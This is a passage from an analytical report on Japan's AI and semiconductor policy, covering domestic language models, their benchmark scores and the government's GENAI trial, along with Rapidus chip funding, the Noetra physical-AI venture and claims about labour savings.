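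The winning team then copied part of the network eight times and added a router that sends each token to some of the copies, called experts. The resulting model, Tanuki-8×8B, was then trained further. It had 47 billion parameters but used only 13 billion at a time. The table gives results from Nishizawa and colleagues' conference slides. Japanese MT-Bench is an automatic test of conversation and writing, scored out of 10. The overall score, out of 1, also covers knowledge and safety. For the blind rating, people compared answers from two unnamed models.

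| Model | Japanese MT-Bench | Overall score | Blind rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 0.78 | 1178 |
| Tanuki-8×8B | 7.1 | 0.57 | 1099 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8 | 0.58 | 893 |
| Tanuki-8B | 6.6 | 0.52 | 1000 |
| Llama-3-Swallow-70B, further trained in Japan | 6.2 | 0.65 | 906 |

Testers preferred Tanuki-8B to a further-trained Llama model about nine times its size, although the Llama model had the better overall score. The University of Tokyo's *東京大学松尾・岩澤研究室 GENIAC プロジェクトにおいて、大規模言語モデル「Tanuki-8×8B」を開発・公開* describes Tanuki's replies as warmer and more natural, but reports that it still trailed the best foreign systems in overall reasoning. The testers came from the development team and the laboratory's own community, so they may have favoured the style they had worked to produce.

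Larger models were not necessarily better at conversation. NII's 172-billion-parameter model scored 6.53 on MT-Bench, about the same as Tanuki-8B, although it had taken far more compute. Models built from scratch and those adapted from foreign models could also score about equally well. By March 2025, a newer version of the further-trained Llama had reached 7.95, and a 100-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company Stockmark had reached 8.0. The university found that repeated tests of one model could differ by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is more than the gap between these two.

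These scores are also hard to compare across studies. GPT-4o scored 8.6 in the Tanuki comparison but 7.29 in NII's 2026 comparison, where the two LLM-jp-4 models scored 7.54 and 7.82. In the Tanuki team's blind test, PLaMo-100B, a large Japanese model, rated 1002, far behind GPT-4o. METI's report that a Japanese model beat GPT-4o therefore means little without the name of the test.

Although Tanuki was described as built "from scratch", it also learned partly from American models. Microsoft's Phi-3 and Nvidia's Nemotron were among the models that wrote its synthetic training text. JST, a Japanese science agency, reported that NII also used an OpenAI model to mark its 2026 tests.

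### Data centres and the ¥10 trillion framework

METI also subsidised cloud companies to give developers access to computing power. The money came from its economic security fund, part of the system set up by the 2022 act that Amari's headquarters had demanded. This is the clearest link between his work and Japan's AI programme, though the link is a law on supplies in general rather than any proposal he made about models.

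By March 2025 the scheme had provided about 9.8 exaFLOPS of compute, or 9.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and METI expected 60 exaFLOPS by March 2028. The 2025 equipment could train a model like NII's in under three days if all of it ran at its rated speed on that one job, but many customers share it and computers rarely sustain their rated speed.

Akimoto's reasons for keeping this equipment in Japan included data security, faster responses and lower spending on foreign services. Recipients of public support included Sakura internet and SoftBank. SoftBank had installed more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs by July 2025. Japan gained control over the buildings and the service but still imported the processors. Electricity is another limit, as some sites wait more than ten years for a grid connection.

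The framework behind Ishiba's pledge of more than 10 trillion yen runs to fiscal 2030. It consists of about 6 trillion yen in subsidies and research contracts and at least 4 trillion yen in financial support, such as investments and loan guarantees. METI hoped it would draw more than 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years. The 10 trillion yen figure is a poor measure of support for language models, because the framework also covers chip plants and includes new financial support for mass-producing advanced chips, the stage Rapidus was approaching.

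### The AI law and the evidence of lag

In 2025 parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. It created a headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers, and required a national AI plan. It also committed the government to shared facilities, training and research. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The law calls for Japan to keep its research capability, which is a broader goal than having its own language model.

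The government opened its case for the AI law with figures on Japan's lag. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* gives private AI investment in 2023 as about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, and $67.2 billion in the United States. The American economy is only about six and a half times as large as Japan's, so size alone does not explain the gap. But the figures exclude public spending and do not separate language models from other AI, so they do not show how good Japanese models are.

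A survey in the communications ministry's 2024 white paper found that only 9 per cent of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States and 56 per cent in China. It also found that 47 per cent of companies in Japan used it for work, compared with 85 per cent in the United States. These are early figures for a fast-moving technology, and they do not show whose models people used. Matsuo told the AI council in the same year that Japan had the third-largest number of ChatGPT users in the world. Low use is a reason to teach people and change workplaces, but if Japan closed the gap by using American models, it would become more dependent on them.

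The digital deficit, Japan's payments abroad for digital services minus its receipts, is a rough measure of dependence. It grew from 5.4 trillion yen in 2023 to 6.7 trillion in 2024. Writing for METI, Tsuruoka (2025) warned in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen the deficit. METI projected that it would reach about 10 trillion yen by 2030, more than Japan paid for crude oil in 2021, assuming that its 2020–2023 growth continued.

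Most of this deficit would exist without language models, since it includes cloud services, online advertising and licence fees for films and music. A weaker yen can also raise the cost in yen even if use does not increase. A domestic model would reduce the deficit only if customers stopped paying for a foreign service, and part of the saving would be spent on imported GPUs, which count as goods rather than services.

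### The plan for a fully domestic model

By September 2025 the government had gone well beyond the LDP's 2023 advice to build on foreign models first. It planned to support a model that Japanese organisations would handle from training data to data centre, according to unnamed sources cited in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025). NICT would provide the data and develop the model with Preferred Networks, and Sakura internet would offer it to users. The government expected ministries, local authorities and companies to adopt it.

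Officials worried about data flowing abroad and about foreign models spreading errors about Japan. Itsunori Onodera, the LDP's policy chief, had asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, and got the answer that they were Chinese territory. This is a good reason to keep DeepSeek out of official work, but a weaker argument against American models. An organisation can also keep its data in Japan by running a downloaded foreign model on its own computers.

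NICT and Preferred Networks released joint models of 2 billion, 8 billion and 31 billion parameters. In March 2026, Preferred Networks released a test version of a commercial model based on them. The government later tested domestic models in its own offices.

Sakura's GPU cloud ran on Nvidia chips, so "fully domestic" did not include the processors. In January 2025 Sakura and Preferred Networks signed a basic agreement with Rapidus to provide Japanese AI infrastructure, which could eventually link the model programme to the chip project Amari had championed. Until Rapidus could make the chips in quantity, Japan would be, in Amari's terms, a maker of models but still a receiver of processors.

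## Japanese models on trial and Amari's later statements, 2026

Amari made his case for chips again, in stronger terms, in an interview that Taipei Times published in March 2026, a month after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi led the LDP to a large election victory. He divided the world into countries that can make the most advanced chips and those that "can only depend on supply by others", much as he had divided it into makers and receivers in his September 2024 interview. He said Japan had to be among the suppliers no matter what, and called this a matter of national survival.

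His view of Japan's partners had changed more. In 2021 he had called South Korea an "extremely difficult country", but now he wanted Japan to stand with it and Taiwan.

Amari said Japan could already make sensors, memory and power chips, and described high-end logic chips as the "missing piece of the puzzle". Shortly before the election, TSMC had told Takaichi that it planned to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan. Amari welcomed having the world's leading contract chipmaker close by, because it would stimulate Japanese industry. So he was content for a Taiwanese company to supply some of Japan's high-end logic chips, provided it made them in Japan. An American AI model running in a Japanese data centre might meet the same standard.

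He also argued that TSMC plants outside Taiwan would help deter a Chinese attack. He did not address whether they could instead weaken deterrence, since countries that no longer rely on Taiwan's factories have less reason to defend the island.

The interview does not cover AI models, American platforms, economic growth or labour shortages. No other press remarks by Amari on these subjects from 2025 or 2026 have been found.

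### Rapidus in 2026

The government became a shareholder in Rapidus in February 2026 by investing 100 billion yen. Thirty-two private investors, most of them companies, put in 167.6 billion yen, more than the 130 billion expected. According to METI's June 2026 update, outside reviewers then approved the company's progress, which released another 631.5 billion yen for research and development, and the government invested a further 150 billion yen in equity on 5 June. Including about 1.7 trillion yen in earlier research contracts, public support totals about 2.6 trillion yen, roughly fifteen times the equity from private investors.

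The state has only 11.5 per cent of the votes in Rapidus, so that managers can decide quickly. According to METI's April 2026 slides, the state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto important decisions on grounds of economic security, and non-voting shares. It can convert the non-voting shares if, for example, the company is heading for insolvency, which would give it at least two-thirds of the votes.

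Rapidus plans to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2027 and to list on the stock market around 2031, and it expects total investment to reach 7 trillion yen, according to Digital Watch's *Japan boosts Rapidus with major semiconductor funding*. The company hopes to raise about 1 trillion yen of private equity and more than 2 trillion in private loans, partly with state guarantees. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so Rapidus will be about two years behind if it keeps to its schedule.

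Koike said in February that Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies, most of them foreign, and that he expected customers to make announcements in the second half of 2026. He was cautious about the 2027 target, saying that trial production was going fairly well but that the company was still at the first stage. Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, called Rapidus a national project that had to succeed. If most of its customers are foreign, however, Rapidus will do more to make Japan indispensable to other countries than to secure Japan's own chip supply, which was Amari's concern when he talked of survival.

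### The GENAI trial

The Digital Agency, which leads the government's digital reforms, began testing domestic language models in GENAI, its AI service for officials. About 100,000 officials gained access in May 2026, and the agency plans to extend it to about 180,000. GENAI already offered Amazon's Nova Lite and several of Anthropic's Claude models, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026).

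The Digital Agency invited applications in December 2025 and selected seven models in March 2026. Its *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) sets out the conditions. A model had to come from a Japanese developer, run on the government's cloud and be secure enough for moderately sensitive documents. The developer had to supply it free until the end of fiscal 2026 and provide test results against leading foreign models. The developer also had to declare whether it had trained the model from scratch or built on another one, and either was acceptable.

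Applicants then took an online test of unseen questions from a set of 50. One sample question tested whether a model would invent the contents of a nonexistent treaty, the "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, when asked for its main points. Others covered administrative law, faulty reasoning, Japanese grammar and the government's official positions. Because officials drew different questions for each company, the test was better suited to setting a minimum standard than to ranking the models.

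The trial covers models from five companies. Three of the models, NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime, run on Sakura internet's cloud, the only Japanese service among the government's approved clouds. NTT and Preferred Networks trained theirs from scratch, while Fujitsu developed the Takane series from a model by the Canadian company Cohere.

The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes the main comparison as a blind A/B test, in which an official sees unlabeled answers from different models in random order and picks the better one. The agency scheduled several rounds at its own offices and at several ministries from September to November 2026. It planned to publish a summary of the results that winter and to start paying for the best models in fiscal 2027.

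With so many officials available, the agency should be able to collect enough votes. A thousand independent comparisons would measure the share of officials who prefer one model with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Their preferences are harder to interpret. An official may choose a fluent answer without noticing that it misstates the law, and the testers who liked Tanuki's warm replies preferred it to models with better overall scores. The type of cloud could also affect the result if it makes one set of models answer faster. eWEEK pointed out that the agency had not published the number of testers, the tasks or its methods for counting errors and costs.

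The agency also both evaluates domestic models and supports their developers. It wants feedback from officials to improve the models, and government purchases to give the developers steady demand. That is a reasonable industrial policy, but it makes it more important to check error rates and costs, because a ministry could otherwise pay for a worse model to support its maker.

### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

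While the agency prepared its trial, the LDP moved away from the idea that Japan's independence depends mainly on having its own general-purpose model. Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published on 19 May, proposed replacing "sovereign AI" with "AI sovereignty". Sovereign AI usually means AI that a country can develop and run with little dependence on foreign data, models or infrastructure. The party thought debate about it risked narrowing to ownership of a domestic model. It used "AI sovereignty" to mean enough control over the whole system, from chips and electricity to data and applications, to keep AI running and to bargain with other countries.

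The white paper calls domestic production a means rather than an end. In defence, vital infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, it asks for autonomy, substitutes and protection against being cut off. Elsewhere, it says, Japanese companies should feel free to use the best foreign technology. The party also wants Japan to stay indispensable through its strengths, and points to the country's 28 per cent share of the world market for chipmaking equipment and 53 per cent share in the main chip materials.

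These are the two concepts in the 2020 proposal from Amari's headquarters, now applied to AI as a whole. They are much stronger evidence of continuity than the single word "autonomy" in the party's 2024 white paper, although they do not prove that Amari himself influenced the new white paper. The new paper also provides the kind of rule for deciding what Japan must control that his interviews lacked, since it starts from how much harm a loss of supply would cause. The cabinet adopted "AI sovereignty" in its second AI plan on 14 July.

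The change of emphasis was partly an admission of weakness. At a government working group in April 2026, one member said that the United States and China had an overwhelming lead in general models and that specialised AI was Japan's only way to win. The minutes do not record the speaker's name, but the group's members included Matsuo, Koike and the heads of several AI companies.

### Noetra and the turn to physical AI

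The government's largest AI project followed this reasoning. On 30 June, Akazawa announced that the state would fund Noetra, a venture of SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to develop a national foundation model with AIST, a public research institute. Asia Times reported that Noetra will receive 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and about 1 trillion yen over five years. Noetra hopes to add about 40 companies as investors and partners.

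The first-year grant is large by Japanese standards. The Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026) puts total AI spending in the draft initial budget for fiscal 2026 at about 503 billion yen, and the grant equals 77 per cent of that. Without this programme, AI spending in the budget would have been lower than the previous year's.

Noetra's model is meant for physical AI, which controls machines such as robots and factory equipment using data from their sensors. A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that a technician has programmed, and programming the robots on a production line can take weeks or months. A newer type of model generates movements from camera images and an instruction. It learns from human demonstrations, recordings of robots and simulations, so it can adapt when a part or a layout changes.

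The web has plenty of text but little data on how a machine vibrates before it fails or how a skilled worker fits a part. Japanese factories, hospitals and care homes can record this kind of data, which foreign developers cannot simply download. Akazawa also mentioned data from disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Such data gives Japan a more plausible way to become indispensable than another general language model would.

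But Japan has yet to turn these experiences into usable training data. The LDP said that the data were scattered among companies, with few common standards, and that worries about privacy and trade secrets discouraged companies from sharing them. It proposed "data factories", where test robots would generate training data on a large scale. Noetra has to persuade competitors to contribute information without exposing their secrets to one another.

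Japan is also not clearly ahead in robots. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides compare nine humanoid robots, none of them Japanese. Five are American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. The slides also describe Cosmos, Nvidia's platform for training physical AI in simulation. A Japanese robot trained with it could depend on American software as well as chips.

The targets for the national model vary. In February, the Cabinet Office and METI wanted it first to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, and then to add more kinds of data. In May, the LDP called for a system that by 2027 would match the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general ability, and for one that could do specialised work in the real world by 2029. Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI, according to Asia Times, but reaching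 the LDP's 2027 target would in practice mean doing so.

The LDP and the government also recognised that a general model might replace specialised ones. If that happens before 2029, Japanese models trained on the country's data may no longer be useful, though the data still will be.

The government's investment figures also call for caution. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push* (Yu, 2026) reports that the June growth roadmap gives AI and chips 101.6 trillion yen out of 370 trillion, and the plan relies on state money to attract private investment. One projection behind the policy puts the physical AI market at 55 trillion yen in 2040. Officials took a research company's estimate of 12.5 trillion yen for 2035 and assumed that annual growth of 34.4 per cent would continue for another five years.

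### Does the case for chips extend to models?

Hironobu Tanba, Noetra's president, made a case for domestic models similar to Amari's. He told Asia Times that a factory's production line could stop if a foreign AI controlled it and a change in foreign law or politics suddenly restricted the AI's use. He also warned that confidential information might leave Japan. In a survey of corporate cyber-defence staff, 67 per cent also worried about data leaks abroad or sudden foreign restrictions, according to Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed*.

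Depending on foreign models is in one way more dangerous than depending on foreign chips. If chip imports stop, the machines already in Japan keep running, but a company that uses a model on a foreign provider's servers can lose access to it the same day. A domestic model is only one way to avoid that danger.

| Choice of model | If the foreign provider withdraws | Where the data go | If GPU imports stop |
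|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model on the provider's servers | Service stops | To the provider, possibly abroad | Service may continue |
| Open foreign model on Japanese machines | The copy keeps working, without new versions | Can stay in Japan | Existing machines keep working |
| Domestic model on Japanese machines | No effect, unless it builds on the provider's technology | Can stay in Japan | Existing machines keep working |

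Open models, which others can download and run, remove much of the danger Tanba described. Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, recommended that Japan use them to prepare for risks. Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research noted in *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリンAI* (2025) that open models also help other countries build their own models, because developers can learn from them.

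Japan would still depend on foreign companies to release the next version, and they could stop. If they did, a country with people who can train models could continue from the last open one. The need to keep those skills is the best argument for paying some Japanese developers to train models, as GENIAC does, and for buying the results, but it is not a reason to use a Japanese model everywhere.

Another argument for domestic AI, with no close equivalent in chips, is that suppliers can use customers' data to improve their models. The LDP gave the example of self-driving cars, where newer systems learn from recordings of driving. Tesla and Waymo were already gathering experience in Japan, and the British company Wayve planned to supply a Japanese carmaker in fiscal 2027. If the foreign systems learn faster because more people use them, Japanese carmakers may find it hard to change supplier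 later. Contracts limiting suppliers' use of the data would help, but they would not give Japan a competing system.

Open and domestic models both need processors, and Tanabe found that Japan got most of its computing power and cloud services from abroad. Preferred Networks designs its own AI processors and offers a cloud service that runs on them, but Rapidus will not be able to supply chips in quantity during Noetra's first years.

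The greatest obstacle is the scale of investment. The Cabinet Office and METI put private AI investment in 2024 at $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. Public funding for Noetra is about $1.2 billion a year, while Anthropic has said it will spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud and chips, according to METI. Japan can afford to train good models, but it would have to spend far more to keep a general model level with the best American ones.

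Japan could also spread its dependence among several suppliers. In June 2026 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released Fugu, a service that passes each task to a combination of other developers' models. Fugu protects a customer against the loss of one provider, though not against an American decision that affects several at once. Taira, who had led the LDP's first AI project team, put some trust in Japan's relationship with the American suppliers. In a Toyo Keizai interview in November 2026, he said the government could now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happened.

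The government's strategy combines these approaches by listing both the ability to develop foundation models and access to several of them as parts of AI sovereignty. This is close to Amari's network of trusted countries, with some domestic capacity in case trust fails. On this reasoning, the case for a domestic model is good where even a short loss of service would be serious, as in defence or power grid control, but weak for office tasks such as summarising a report.

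### The claim about 12 million workers

Japan's shortage of workers gives the government another reason to promote AI. In its slides, the Cabinet Office says that robots, automated driving and AI could cut working time by an average of 17.2 per cent, equivalent to about 12 million workers. It compares this with a fall of about 15 million in the working-age population outside Tokyo over 30 years. The 17.2 per cent figure comes from a report on AI and the Japanese economy published on 29 January 2025 by Mizuho Research & Technologies, part of the Mizuho banking group.

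It is a projection. The figure of 12 million is not separate evidence, since it is roughly 17.2 per cent of Japan's workforce of about 68 million. It also represents hours saved across the economy, not 12 million people free to take other jobs. A nurse who saves an hour a day on records, for example, is still needed on the ward.

The slides also put the gain in labour productivity at 1.3 per cent a year. Producing the same output in 17.2 per cent less time requires productivity to rise by about 21 per cent, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.172) ≈ 1.21. At 1.3 per cent a year, that would take 14 to 15 years. If the two figures describe the same gains, the saving is long-term and will do little for employers who are short of staff now.

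The evidence so far covers how widely AI is used, not how many hours it saves. Microsoft estimated that 22.5 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI in early 2026, up from 19.1 per cent in the second half of 2025. In a communications ministry survey, 55.2 per cent of companies used it for work in fiscal 2024. But adoption was only 8.9 per cent in health, care and welfare and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). Japan badly needs workers in these fields.

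The type of work explains part of the difference. In February the government cited a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 46 per cent of tasks in office support but only 1 per cent in cleaning buildings and streets. Language models can save time on paperwork, but lifting patients and delivering parcels require machines, so the projection also depends on physical AI, such as robots and automated driving, which Japan has hardly begun to use.

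The projected saving in care-home hours is the same for American and Japanese systems of equal quality, and a care home loses time if it waits for a domestic model that arrives late. A Japanese system would have an advantage if data from Japanese care homes made it better at the work, but Noetra has not yet shown that it does.
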